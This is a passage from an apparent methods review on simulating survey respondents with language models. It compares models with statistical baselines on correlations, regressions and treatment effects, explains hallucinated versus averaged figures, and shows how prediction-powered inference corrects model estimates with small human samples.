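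The statistical model in the second row is a Gaussian copula, which reproduces the percentages and correlations of the data it was fitted to. It scored about the same as the best language model, but it needed 163 completed questionnaires, so it can't be used for a questionnaire that nobody has answered yet. The ranking depends on how the overall score weights its parts. With more weight on the indirect effect and group differences, MiniMax M3 scored 0.80 and the copula 0.70.

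The language models' errors resembled simulation B. In the simulated data, 67% of pairs of scales failed a standard test of whether they measure different things, compared with 33% in the human data. An analyst might conclude that the questionnaire measures one general attitude and could be much shorter, even though real employees distinguish between its parts.

All the models recovered the broad pattern, in which answers to questions about engagement are correlated with each other, as are answers to questions about performance. That is enough to suggest how to group questions in a draft, but not to calculate the sample size for a study, which depends on how strong the correlations are and how much people vary. The paper recommends using a statistical model such as the copula to calculate sample size.

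### Regression coefficients

A regression uses many correlations at once, so small errors in them can add up to a wrong conclusion. One test is to fit the regression to simulated people and use it to predict the outcomes of real people. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for predictions that do worse than that.

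In the Lithuanian study, the researchers predicted people's work performance from their engagement and their attitudes to change. A regression fitted to real employees had an R² of 0.28 on employees not used to fit it. Regressions fitted to the language models' simulated employees had an average R² of −0.14, and 20 of the 37 values were negative. Four language models matched the result from real employees, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.30. MiniMax M3, which had the best overall score, got −0.24.

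R² can also be negative because the simulated averages are wrong, even if the relationships are right, so the checker should compare the coefficients too. If the coefficients match and only the averages are wrong, the simulated data may still show which traits matter.

The models reproduced the direction of the relationship more reliably than its size. Among the real employees, those with a more positive attitude to change tended to be more engaged, and more engaged employees tended to perform better. The strength of this indirect path from attitude to performance was 0.16. The path was also positive in 36 of the 37 models, but its median strength was 0.42, more than twice the human figure.

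Models can also produce relationships that the human data don't support. The researchers tested seven other indirect paths that were not statistically significant among the real employees. Four were significant in the models' pooled answers. Pooling gives a very large sample, in which even tiny effects are significant, and some of the paths might be real but too weak to detect in 263 people. But individual models, with about 100 simulated people each, produced a median of two significant paths out of seven. Anyone searching simulated data for new relationships is likely to find some false ones.

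More detail about each person can help a model reproduce complex relationships between answers. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier regression on retirement saving with simulated Americans. Simulated people built only from demographics reproduced the finding that risk tolerance, financial knowledge and thinking about the future each predict saving, but not the interactions between them, such as risk tolerance mattering more for people with a certain level of knowledge. Simulated people built from respondents' other survey answers showed significant interactions, although some effects still had the wrong size or direction. Demographic profiles would therefore be a poor basis for a study of which savers to target, because its results would depend on those interactions.

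### Effects of an experimental treatment

In an experiment, researchers give a randomly chosen group a message or other treatment and compare its answers with those of a control group. The effect is the difference between the groups, so a model can give realistic answers and still get the effect wrong. Suppose a message raises average belief in climate change from 60 to 63 on a 100-point scale. A model that predicts 50 for the control group and 53 for the treated group is 10 points too low for both but gets the effect right. A model that predicts 61 for both groups is much closer to the real answers but shows no effect.

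Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this with an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. It compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action with a control group. Three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, received each person's profile and any treatment text, then predicted the person's belief, support for climate policies and effort on a task that led to tree planting. The researchers compared them with two regressions that had learned from human data:

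| Average error, on 100-point scales | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3–26.1 points | 23.0–23.7 points |
| Treatment effects | 8.7–9.4 points | 4.3–4.4 points |

The language models' error was 1.07 times the regressions' error on individual answers but 2.10 times on effects. The second ratio may understate the difference, because the researchers calculated effects separately for each country, where each group had about 80 people on average. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone would produce an average error of about 3 points in each measured effect. That noise adds to both methods' errors and brings the ratio closer to 1.

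Choosing a prompt for the realism of its individual answers usually made estimates of effects less accurate. Li and Ji tried several prompts on the control group, where a researcher could compare answers but not effects. The prompt with the smallest error on individual answers included examples from similar people. It increased the error on effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome, and for Claude's predictions of effort the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which had the model reason from a psychological theory about how values lead to action, reduced the error on effects in eight of the nine combinations, but it did not consistently do better on the control-group comparison.

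Comparing correlations would not have identified the better prompt either. Among real people, belief in climate change and effort on the task had a correlation of only 0.11. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated people, the correlation was 0.39 under the basic prompt and 0.75 under the theory prompt, even though the theory prompt gave the most accurate effects overall. A checker who wants to know whether simulated effects are accurate therefore has to test them directly.

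The most favorable evidence comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, which used GPT-4 to simulate 70 US survey experiments with 119,330 participants. Many of the results were published after the model's training cutoff, so memorization is unlikely to explain all of the success. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reanalyzed 156 effects that the original experimenters had predicted. The simulated and real effects correlated at 0.81, so GPT-4 was good at distinguishing stronger treatments from weaker ones.

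GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the sizes of the effects. Its estimates reduced the squared error by only 10% compared with predicting that no treatment had any effect. When Shao and colleagues multiplied the estimates by a factor learned from the other experiments, the reduction rose to 66%. The estimates were useful, but a researcher needed results from real experiments to scale them correctly.

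Predicting no effect is an important baseline because many real effects are small. Shao and colleagues counted how often an estimate passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations. GPT-4's estimates passed for 58 of the 156 effects, while predicting zero every time passed for 72. The 16 tests that GPT-4 passed and the zero prediction failed are better evidence of skill than the total of 58, because a model that didn't respond to treatments at all would have passed only about 1.6 of them by chance.

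Newer models can have the same problem. Shao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate two experiments that told people how many others support action on climate change. The model passed three of four equivalence tests on people's intentions, but predicting no effect would have passed all four. The information changed real people's beliefs about others' views by 0.351 standard deviations and the simulated people's by only 0.065. The model did correctly predict that beliefs would change more among people who had underestimated others' support.

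A team with 20 possible messages could still use a model to choose five to test on people if the model had ranked similar messages correctly in past experiments. Li and Ji recommend checking each type of outcome separately, because a model that predicts changes in belief may not predict changes in behavior.

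## Telling hallucinated figures from averaged ones

Suppose a user asks what share of adults in a region have diabetes, and the model answers 11% when the true figure is 16%. The 11% may have no basis, or it may be the national figure. The two faults need different remedies, but the error is 5 points either way, so the user can't tell from its size which fault caused it.

### Why models invent figures

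Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from patterns that recur across millions of documents. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can't work out a date it hasn't learned, though it can still produce a plausible one. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

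They also derive a rough lower limit on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once indicate how many others the text leaves out, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many more. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many pages repeat it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contains an earlier version of this result.

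A model can estimate a population figure from related figures, which it can't do with a person's birthday. It can infer that the share of US adults with diabetes is somewhere between 10% and 20%, but not whether it is 15.8% or 15.2%. Invented statistics therefore tend to look reasonable. The inability to infer exact figures may also explain why models did so badly on the Nigerian figures in *NaijaFacts*, many of which may appear in only one PDF table.

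In the second stage, developers train the model to give helpful answers, which could teach it to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. But most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model with a 20% chance of guessing a figure correctly scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and zero by declining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

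They propose stating a penalty in each test question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. The model with a 20% chance would lose an average of 7 points per guess.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models guess when they don't know the answer. Its 3,000 questions require written answers rather than a choice from a list (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). The "hallucination rate" is wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. Around the start of November 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis reported much higher rates for other leading models, including 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in late October (*Gemini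 4 Carbon is the new #1*) and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*).

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but it was not the safest model. Its net score was 46, compared with 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, about 22% of Claude Fable 5.1's answers were wrong. On the same assumption, Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

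A hallucination rate means little without its definition, and the rates published for GPT-6 Astra are too far apart to be measures of the same thing. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the model's rate at 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post first gave the rate as 4.2%, then as 2% a few hours later.

The questions in AA-Omniscience cover fields such as law, health and software, so its rates don't measure how often a model guesses at population facts. A checker can calculate the rate for population facts from a recall test. In the earlier example of two models with 50 right answers out of 100, the rate is 100% for the model that never declined and 20% for the one that declined 40 questions.

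### Why a best guess hides differences

Averaging can happen even when a model has learned accurate facts about a group. Suppose it has to predict a number for each member and has no information that distinguishes them. If it gives everyone the same guess, the average squared error is:

average squared error = variance within the group + (guess − group mean)²

The best prediction for each member is the group's mean, because the part of the error that depends on the guess is zero when the guess equals the mean. But giving every member that value describes the group wrongly, because it makes all the members identical.

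If the score counts exact matches instead, the best guess is the most common answer. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, prove this and propose it as a reason why simulated respondents give uniform answers. Suppose 60% of a group answer yes, and the model answers yes with probability q. The chance that it matches a random member is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q. This is highest when q is 1, so a model that always answers yes matches 60% of the time. A model that copied the group's 60–40 split would match only 52%.

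Li and colleagues attribute this pressure partly to next-word training, but that training doesn't reward always giving the most common answer. Its penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If 60% of answers are yes and 40% are no, the average penalty is smallest when the model gives yes a probability of 60%. Kalai and colleagues show that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after the first stage of training and less so after later training. The later training is therefore a more likely cause, along with software settings that always pick the most probable word.

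### Two groups and a correct topline

To see what averaging does to a survey, the checker can split the variation in the answers into two parts, using the law of total variance:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between the group means

Take two groups of equal size, in which 60% and 40% say yes. With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the variance within each group is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The group means are each 0.1 from the overall mean of 0.5, so the variance between them is 0.1², or 0.01. The table compares this survey with three faulty simulations:

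| | Group A | Group B | Topline | Variance between | Variance within | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Everyone gets their group's mean | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Everyone gives their group's majority answer | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both groups move toward the middle | 52% | 48% | 50% | 0.0004 | 0.2496 | 0.25 |

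All three simulations have the correct topline. Giving everyone their group's mean keeps only 4% of the total variance. Giving everyone their group's majority answer keeps all of it but moves it from within the groups to between them. A checker who compares only the total variance with the survey's would pass both of the last two rows, even though one widens a 20-point gap between groups to 100 points and the other shrinks it to 4.

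This can explain some of the conflicting findings about subgroups. Majority answers widen a gap when the groups are on opposite sides of 50% and erase it when they are on the same side. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other say yes, both become 100%. The same model can therefore exaggerate group differences on one question and erase them on the next. Pew's simulated respondents exaggerated demographic differences and made some answers look nearly universal, and majority answers would produce both faults. Verasight's simulated Democrats and Republicans were too alike, which fits the last row. Its model gave probabilities instead of single answers, so the tally didn't turn small majorities into unanimous ones. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies in which some outcomes matched human data and others distorted groups.

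### Evidence that models average

Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three Llama models on two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, about abortion and unauthorized immigrants. They described 395 kinds of people by sex, race, education and religion, and read the probability that the model gave each answer. For each kind of person, they calculated the variation ratio, which is the share of answers other than the most common one. A ratio below 5% means near-unanimity:

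| Groups that were nearly unanimous | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | Nearly all |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | Nearly all |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | Nearly all |

The survey's percentages are probably too high. Its 6,475 respondents average only 16 per group, and a group with a single respondent is unanimous by definition. The real difference between people and GPT-4 is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

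The paper's title refers to the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people adopt without reflection. On this view, a model playing a Catholic woman gives the answer that people generally attribute to Catholic women, rather than the answer of one Catholic woman picked at random.

A second test checked whether the figures for the groups add up to the figure for the whole. In a real survey they must, because every figure comes from the same people. When the descriptions gave at most sex, race and education, GPT-4's main answer on abortion was that it should always be a woman's choice. When religion was added, the main answer became that abortion should be allowed only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. The immigration answers were more consistent, but mostly because the models gave nearly everyone the same answer.

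Accuracy at predicting individuals' answers didn't reveal the problem. GPT-4's abortion answers had a 49% chance of matching a random member of the same group, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. A model that reproduced each group's real split perfectly would have matched 44% of the time, and one that always gave the majority answer would have matched 56%. Anyone choosing a model by exact matches would therefore prefer GPT-4 to the one that reproduced the real splits.

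Boelaert and colleagues introduced the term "machine bias" in 2025 for a related pattern. According to Li and colleagues, the study found errors in unpredictable directions and far too little variation between groups. If models simply reflected the views of the people who write most online, their errors should consistently favor those views. Correcting for a general liberal or conservative lean would not fix the errors the study found, because their direction changes from question to question.

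The broadest test covers 30 countries and 42 questions from the European Social Survey. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) simulated 685 real respondents per country with two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families. When Qwen received only gender, age and birth year, its country averages had a median correlation of −0.03 with the real ones. Adding the country's name raised this to 0.52, and giving the name alone worked just as well. With the full profile of 20 facts, the correlation was 0.44, so the model's answers depended mainly on the country and hardly on the individual.

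It also shrank the differences between and within countries. With the full profile, the standard deviation was 28% of the real one between countries and about 60% within them, which is about 8% and 36% of the real variance. Random differences between runs accounted for 95% of the remaining variation within countries. The typical correlation between the simulated answers and the real people's answers was at most 0.03 in the main tests, compared with 0.21 for a regression on five demographic traits.

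On 41 of the 42 questions, a simple average of the survey results from a country's neighbors was closer to the country's real average than the model's estimate was. The neighbor average was typically off by about 6% of the length of the scale, compared with 18% for the model. Averaging alone therefore doesn't explain all of the model's error, because an accurate regional average would have been a fairly good estimate. The model's averages were also too high overall in every country. Larger models may do better.

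### Four tests and their limits

| Test | What an invented figure does | What an averaged figure does |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the source | Appears in no source | May appear in a source, for a larger group |
| Repeat the question in new conversations | Often changes | Usually stays about the same |
| Compare the error with the parent group's figure | Misses in no consistent direction | Misses toward the parent group |
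| Measure variation within groups | Test doesn't apply to a single figure | Varies too little, or only at random |

**Tracing** a figure to its source is the most direct test when the model presents the figure as published. A real source confirms the figure only if it contains the number itself. An estimate has no source to trace, and it isn't a hallucination if the model presents it as an estimate.

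Different answers to a repeated question are evidence of guessing, because a model that hasn't learned a figure may give several plausible ones. If it chose evenly among ten percentages, three attempts would all agree only 1% of the time. But matching answers are not evidence of accuracy, because some guesses are stable. A model that gives one wrong figure 80% of the time would give it three times in a row about half the time, and a model set to always pick the most probable word may never vary.

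Repetition is even less use against averaging, because the pull toward a typical answer is the same in every run. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr demonstrated this with a survey on plant-based meat alternatives, as CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026) describes in *Consistently Wrong*. They ran it in three weekly waves, with a new human sample each week, and generated 21 synthetic datasets using ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. They then checked how well each method reproduced its own results:

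| Source of the answers | Consistency checks passed |
|---|---|
| Model writes many respondents at once | 59% |
| Model builds respondents one after another | 75% |
| Model first creates varied personas, then expands them into a sample | 86% |
| People | 87% |

The third method was almost as consistent as people, but agreement with the human answers stayed below 50% in nearly all the synthetic conditions. The improvements in method had made the synthetic samples much more consistent but only slightly more accurate. The human samples came from Prolific, an online panel that people sign up for, so they are not a perfect reference, but that can't explain why consistency improved so much more than accuracy.

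Simulated individuals can also be too consistent, since real people sometimes change their answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) therefore divides the model's consistency by that of people who answered the same questions twice, and treats a ratio above or below 1 as a fault. In one of its surveys, people gave their two sets of answers ten days apart.

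*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) uses Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 90% of simulated people say yes in both rounds, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. Actual agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of only 0.44. If everyone says yes both times, which is a sign of averaging, agreement is perfect but kappa is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

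**Comparing the error with the parent group** works best with several subgroups. The table below uses real diabetes rates by age and two made-up models, each with an average error of 4.2 points. The parent group is all adults, whose rate is 15.8%.

| Age | Survey | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 3.6% | 9.7% | 7.8% |
| 40–59 | 17.7% | 16.8% | 13.5% |
| 60+ | 27.3% | 21.6% | 31.5% |

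Each of Model 1's figures is halfway between the true rate and the parent figure of 15.8%, so it is averaging. Model 2's errors have no such pattern. Three groups are too few to be sure, because random errors would all fall in the direction of the parent figure about one time in eight. With ten groups, that would happen about one time in a thousand. The test is also of little use for a group such as 40- to 59-year-olds, whose true rate is already close to the parent figure. In small subgroups, sampling error can spread out the survey's figures and make an accurate model look as if it were averaging.

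The checker should also compare the answer with figures for other years. If it matches one of them, the model probably recalled an outdated figure. Such recall may explain some of ChatGPT's wrong growth rates in the IMF test. As with any recall test, the checker should list the candidate figures before making the comparison.

To measure variation within groups, a checker needs simulated respondents or a stated distribution. The checker calculates the variance within and between groups and compares both with the survey. Running the simulation twice shows whether the variation reflects consistent differences between respondents or only noise. In Wang's study, one run produced about a third of the real variance within countries, but a second run showed that almost none of this simulated variance was tied to particular respondents.

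### When both faults occur together

Suppose a user asks for the official rate of some illness in a small country. The model answers "9.4%, according to the Ministry of Health", but 9.4% is the average for the region and the ministry has published no such figure. The number is an average, and the claim about its source is a hallucination. Checking the ministry's publications would expose the error, but repeating the question may not, because the regional average is stable and the model may name the same ministry every time.

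The 9.4% could still be useful. Wang's neighboring-country averages were fairly accurate, so a regional figure may be a reasonable estimate for a country without data. The answer would be acceptable if it read "about 9%, based on the regional average". The checker should grade the number as an estimate and the citation as a failed recall, because giving both a single grade would mean either accepting the false source or rejecting a useful estimate.

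A model can also recall the correct figures and still simulate a population that doesn't match them. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys*, asked GPT-3.5, now an old model, to draw random samples of Americans. One sample of 200 was 21% Black, 14% Asian and 44% white, compared with 12%, 6% and 58% in the census. Black people remained overrepresented even when the model had the correct population figures. Looking up the figures would not have helped in such a case, because the error was in how the model drew the sample.

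The simulated adults in the same sample were too young. Their median age was 38, close to the census median of 38.8, but the census figure includes children, and nobody in the sample was under 18 or over 70.

Some errors come from neither hallucination nor averaging. In Wang's main test, the model ranked countries in reverse order on 11 of the 42 questions. On 10 of those, a higher number meant a less favorable or less frequent answer, the opposite of what a reader would expect from the question. The prompt gave the range of numbers but not what the ends meant. In a follow-up test, labeling the ends in words largely eliminated the reversals. Before deciding that a model has invented or averaged an answer, it is worth checking that it was given the same answer scale as the survey respondents.

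### Choosing a remedy

| Fault | What can help | What won't help |
|---|---|---|
| Invented figure | Looking it up in the named source, or letting the model decline | Averaging several attempts |
| Invented source for a reasonable estimate | Removing the citation and giving a range | Asking the model to confirm the source |
| Simulated people are too alike | Asking for probabilities, or adding informative facts about each person | Simulating more people |
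| Groups are too alike or too different | Adjusting the gaps with human data | Correcting only the topline |

Averaging several invented figures gives a steadier number that still has no basis. A database lookup supplies the missing fact. If no such database exists, the model should decline to answer or label its answer as an estimate. Users can ask for this in the prompt, but DeepSeek-V3 made up birthdays even after researchers told it to answer only if it knew.

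Letting a model say "I don't know" doesn't fix simulated respondents whose answers are too typical. Asking for probabilities instead of single answers can help. Raising the temperature also makes answers more varied, but the extra variation is random and doesn't make any simulated respondent more like the real person it represents.

Simulating more people doesn't help much either. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on four tasks and found that the match with the population leveled off at about 50 to 100 simulated people.

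Better descriptions are more promising. In three of the four tasks, the most informative fifth of the facts about a person carried about half of the information useful for predicting the answer. Half of the facts, chosen to favor the informative ones, captured 79% to 86% of it, compared with 44% to 47% for a random half. But identifying those facts requires real answers. Better predictions for individuals also sometimes came with a worse match for the population, so the checker has to test both after changing the descriptions.

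Li and colleagues suggest another way to get more varied answers, which is to ask the model about many narrow subgroups and weight each result by the subgroup's share of the population. For GPT-4's answers about abortion, this increased variety but made the figures for women less accurate, because the narrower descriptions shifted the main answer. More variety is an improvement only if the added answers are about as common as they are among people.

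A checker who knows that a model is averaging still can't tell from its answers how much to correct them. In the two-group example, the 4-point gap has to be multiplied by five. Another question might need a smaller correction, or one in the opposite direction, and the checker needs answers from real members of both groups to find out which.

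## Correcting model answers with a small human sample

A small random sample of real people can show how far a model's answers are off, and in which direction. Rectification subtracts that error from the model's result. The version that statisticians have studied most is called prediction-powered inference, and it has four steps:

1. Simulate answers for many people whose traits match the population's.
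2. Ask a small random sample of real people the same question.
3. Simulate those same people, with the same model and prompt.
4. Average the real answers minus the simulated ones for the people in the sample, and add the result to the average from step 1.

If y is a real person's answer and f is the model's answer for that person, the estimate is:

estimate = mean of f over the N simulated people + mean of (y − f) over the n real people

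Suppose 62% of 10,000 simulated people say yes. Among 400 real people, 51% say yes, but the model predicts that 60% of them would. The model is 9 points too high for this sample, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 9, or 53%.

The estimate is higher than the human result of 51% because the model's answers suggest that these 400 people happen to lean slightly more toward no than the population does. Their simulated share of yes answers is 60%, while the population's is 62%. The method adds this two-point difference to the human result, and 51 + (62 − 60) is also 53%.

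This only works if the model gives different answers for different people. If it produces only a single estimate that 62% of the population would say yes, the best guess for the 400 people is also 62%, and the correction gives 62 + (51 − 62) = 51%, the same as the interviews.

### When the correction beats the interviews alone

The variance of the corrected estimate is:

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

The first term is small because it is easy to simulate many people. The second depends on how much the model's error varies from person to person. If the model's answers were exactly 9 points too high for everyone on a 100-point scale, the second term would be zero, because a few interviews would be enough to measure the error.

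For a yes-or-no question, Var(y − f) is the share of people whose real and simulated answers disagree, minus the square of the average error. Suppose the answers disagree for 15% of the 400 people, with 48 simulated yeses for people who said no and 12 simulated noes for people who said yes. The variance is 0.15 − 0.09², or 0.142, and the standard error of the estimate is 1.9 points. The 400 interviews alone have a standard error of 2.5 points, and reducing it to 1.9 would take about 660 interviews.

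If the answers disagree for 30% of people, the standard error is 2.7 points. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is less precise than one from the interviews alone. In this example, the simulation improves precision only if the answers disagree for less than about 25% of people. Simulating a million people instead of 10,000 would barely change that threshold.

### Weighting the model by its usefulness

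Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this problem by adding a weight, λ:

estimate = human mean + λ × (simulated mean for the population − simulated mean for the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. For an average or a percentage, the best weight is:

λ = Cov(y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

With 30% disagreement, the best weight is about 0.4. The estimate becomes 51 + 0.4 × 2, or 51.8%, with a standard error of 2.3 points. The 400 interviews now give the same precision as about 475 interviews alone would, compared with about 330 under the basic method. In large samples, the tuned version is never less precise than the interviews alone, but this may not hold in small samples, where the weight is a rough estimate.

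With many simulated people, the effective sample size is n / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between real and simulated answers:

| Correlation | What 400 interviews are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 417 |
| 0.4 | 476 |
| 0.6 | 625 |
| 0.8 | 1,111 |

The example with 15% disagreement has a correlation of about 0.7, which is optimistic. At the digital twins' average correlation of 0.20, the model adds as much information as 17 interviews. Twins are also impractical here, because the prompt can only use facts that are available for everyone in both groups. They would require detailed data on all 10,000 people, but the larger group usually comes from a census file with a dozen or so traits.

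Rectification can't restore differences between people that a model has averaged away. If the model gives everyone the typical answer, the correction removes any bias in the topline, but the simulated answers add no information to the interviews.

### What researchers have gained so far

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on three questions. One, from NHANES, was how many calories people ate in a day. The other two, from Pew's panel, were how people's standard of living compares with their parents' and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The study used four small models and corrected each result with 100 human answers.

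They produced the simulated answers in four ways, two of which involved fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of data. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value, and the gain in effective sample size from the tuned correction:

| How the model produced the answers | Error before | Error after | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
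| Prompt with demographic facts | 56% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Prompt with a persona based on earlier answers | 51% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Fine-tuned on earlier rounds of the survey | 35% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned on other survey questions | 86% | 3.5% | 1.3% |

The large fall in error is mostly due to the 100 people's answers. The average weight on the model was between 0.05 and 0.3, so the corrected estimates were mostly human answers, which would have been unbiased without any model. The last column better measures the models' contribution, which was equivalent to between one and seven extra interviews per hundred. The largest gain for a single question was 14%, for calories. Without the weight, the correction shrank the effective sample by about a third or more on average.

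Larger tests have found similar gains. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska, Howes and van Loon that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. Adding the simulated decisions raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data to measure the model's error reliably might be just as satisfied with the human data alone. If the gain is only a few percent, the researcher often will be.

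Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, applied the tuned correction to 68 questions answered by digital twins and 133 from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study. The correction reduced the average squared error by 3.6% for the first set and 1.5% for the second, so 400 interviews with it would be as accurate as about 415 and 406 without it. The best weight on the model's answers was zero for 26 of the 68 questions and 40 of the 133, so the model didn't help with roughly a third of the questions.

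They gained more by changing how many people answered each question. If every interview costs the same and every question matters equally, the best number of respondents is proportional to the square root of the variance left after the correction. A question with four times as much remaining variance gets twice as many people. They predicted this variance from the wording of each question, using past questions that both people and models had answered. Together with the correction, this allocation reduced the squared error by 11.4% and 10.5%. Some of that gain may not require a language model, because a survey designer can also assign more respondents to questions on which people's answers vary more.

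*Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) adds a limited number of simulated answers to the human ones and counts each simulated answer as less than a full answer. This resembles the limit that Huang and colleagues place on simulated samples.

### Fine-tuning the model or measuring its error

A team with 1,000 human answers could use some of them to fine-tune the model and the rest to correct its estimates. Using the same answers for both would make the correction too small, because the model would look too accurate on the people it had trained on. Choosing the prompt that best fits the sample causes a milder version of the same problem.

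Krsteski and colleagues tried several ways to divide 1,000 answers about diet between fine-tuning and correction. The error was smallest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using more for fine-tuning tended to increase the effective sample size, but the results became less accurate and less predictable. They recommend keeping most of the answers for correction.

Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, derived a simple test of whether fine-tuning is worthwhile. If s of the n human answers go to fine-tuning, the correction has only n − s left. With many simulated people, the result beats a plain average of all n answers only if:

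R² > s/n

If fine-tuning uses 200 of 1,000 human answers, the fine-tuned model has to account for more than 20% of the variation in human answers to make up for the smaller sample left for the correction. That requires a correlation of about 0.45 between the model's answers and people's, which the model won't reach on many opinion questions.

Ye and colleagues also recommend training the model to make its errors vary as little as possible, even if the errors stay large, because the correction removes a constant error. On a set of wine reviews, their method needed 48% to 54% fewer human ratings than a plain average to reach the same accuracy. But a wine's rating is probably much easier to predict from its review than a person's opinions are from their age and education, so the reduction is unlikely to be as large in surveys.

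Fine-tuning on earlier surveys avoids the trade-off because it uses up none of the new interviews.

### Correcting groups separately

A correction for the whole population can leave every subgroup wrong. In the earlier two-group example, the model gives 52% for group A and 48% for group B, when the true figures are 60% and 40%. Its overall figure is right, so the correction doesn't change either group's estimate.

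*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that interviewing more people doesn't reduce this kind of bias. The same problem affects experiments if the model's error differs between the treated and control groups, because a correction shared by both groups cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other.

The remedy is to measure the error in each group and correct each group's estimate separately, by +8 points for group A and −8 for group B. This takes many more interviews. With 200 people in each group, the 20-point gap estimated from interviews alone would have a standard error of almost 5 points, and adding a weak model's answers would reduce that only slightly.

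Krsteski and colleagues found that, in the diet data, a shared correction reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. The errors fell in the other five groups they checked, which were defined by race or income.

### What has to be true of the sample

The real people have to be a random sample of the target population, and the simulated people have to represent that same population. If the survey uses weights, both averages need them.

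Suppose the 400 people come from an opt-in panel whose members say yes 5 points more often than other people with the same traits. The model receives only the traits, so its answers stay the same. The human share becomes 56% and the estimate 58%, but the standard error does not reflect this bias. Rectification corrects the model's bias but not the survey's, so nonresponse and bogus answers can still bias the estimate.

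A mismatch in the simulated population also carries over to the result. If the 10,000 profiles include too many graduates, raising the simulated share from 62% to 66%, the basic method gives 57%. The checker can look for this by comparing the two simulated shares. With samples of these sizes, chance alone would rarely put them more than 5 points apart, so a larger gap suggests the two groups come from different populations.

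A correction has to be calculated and applied with the same question, date, model and prompt. Suppose a model estimates that 40% of US adults use ChatGPT. In early 2025, when Pew's figure was 34%, the right correction was −6 points. Applying that correction to the same estimate in February 2026 would still give 34%, although Pew's figure had risen to 44%. A correction calculated for a similar question, or before the company updated the model, can also be wrong.

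There is no standard minimum number of interviews. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) explains that the number depends on factors including the response rate, the survey weights, how much the answers vary and which subgroups matter. Krsteski and colleagues removed most of the models' bias with a hundred interviews. But a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 10 points for a percentage near 50%, and a model whose answers have a correlation of 0.2 with people's answers would reduce it only to about 9.8.

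### The same correction without a language model

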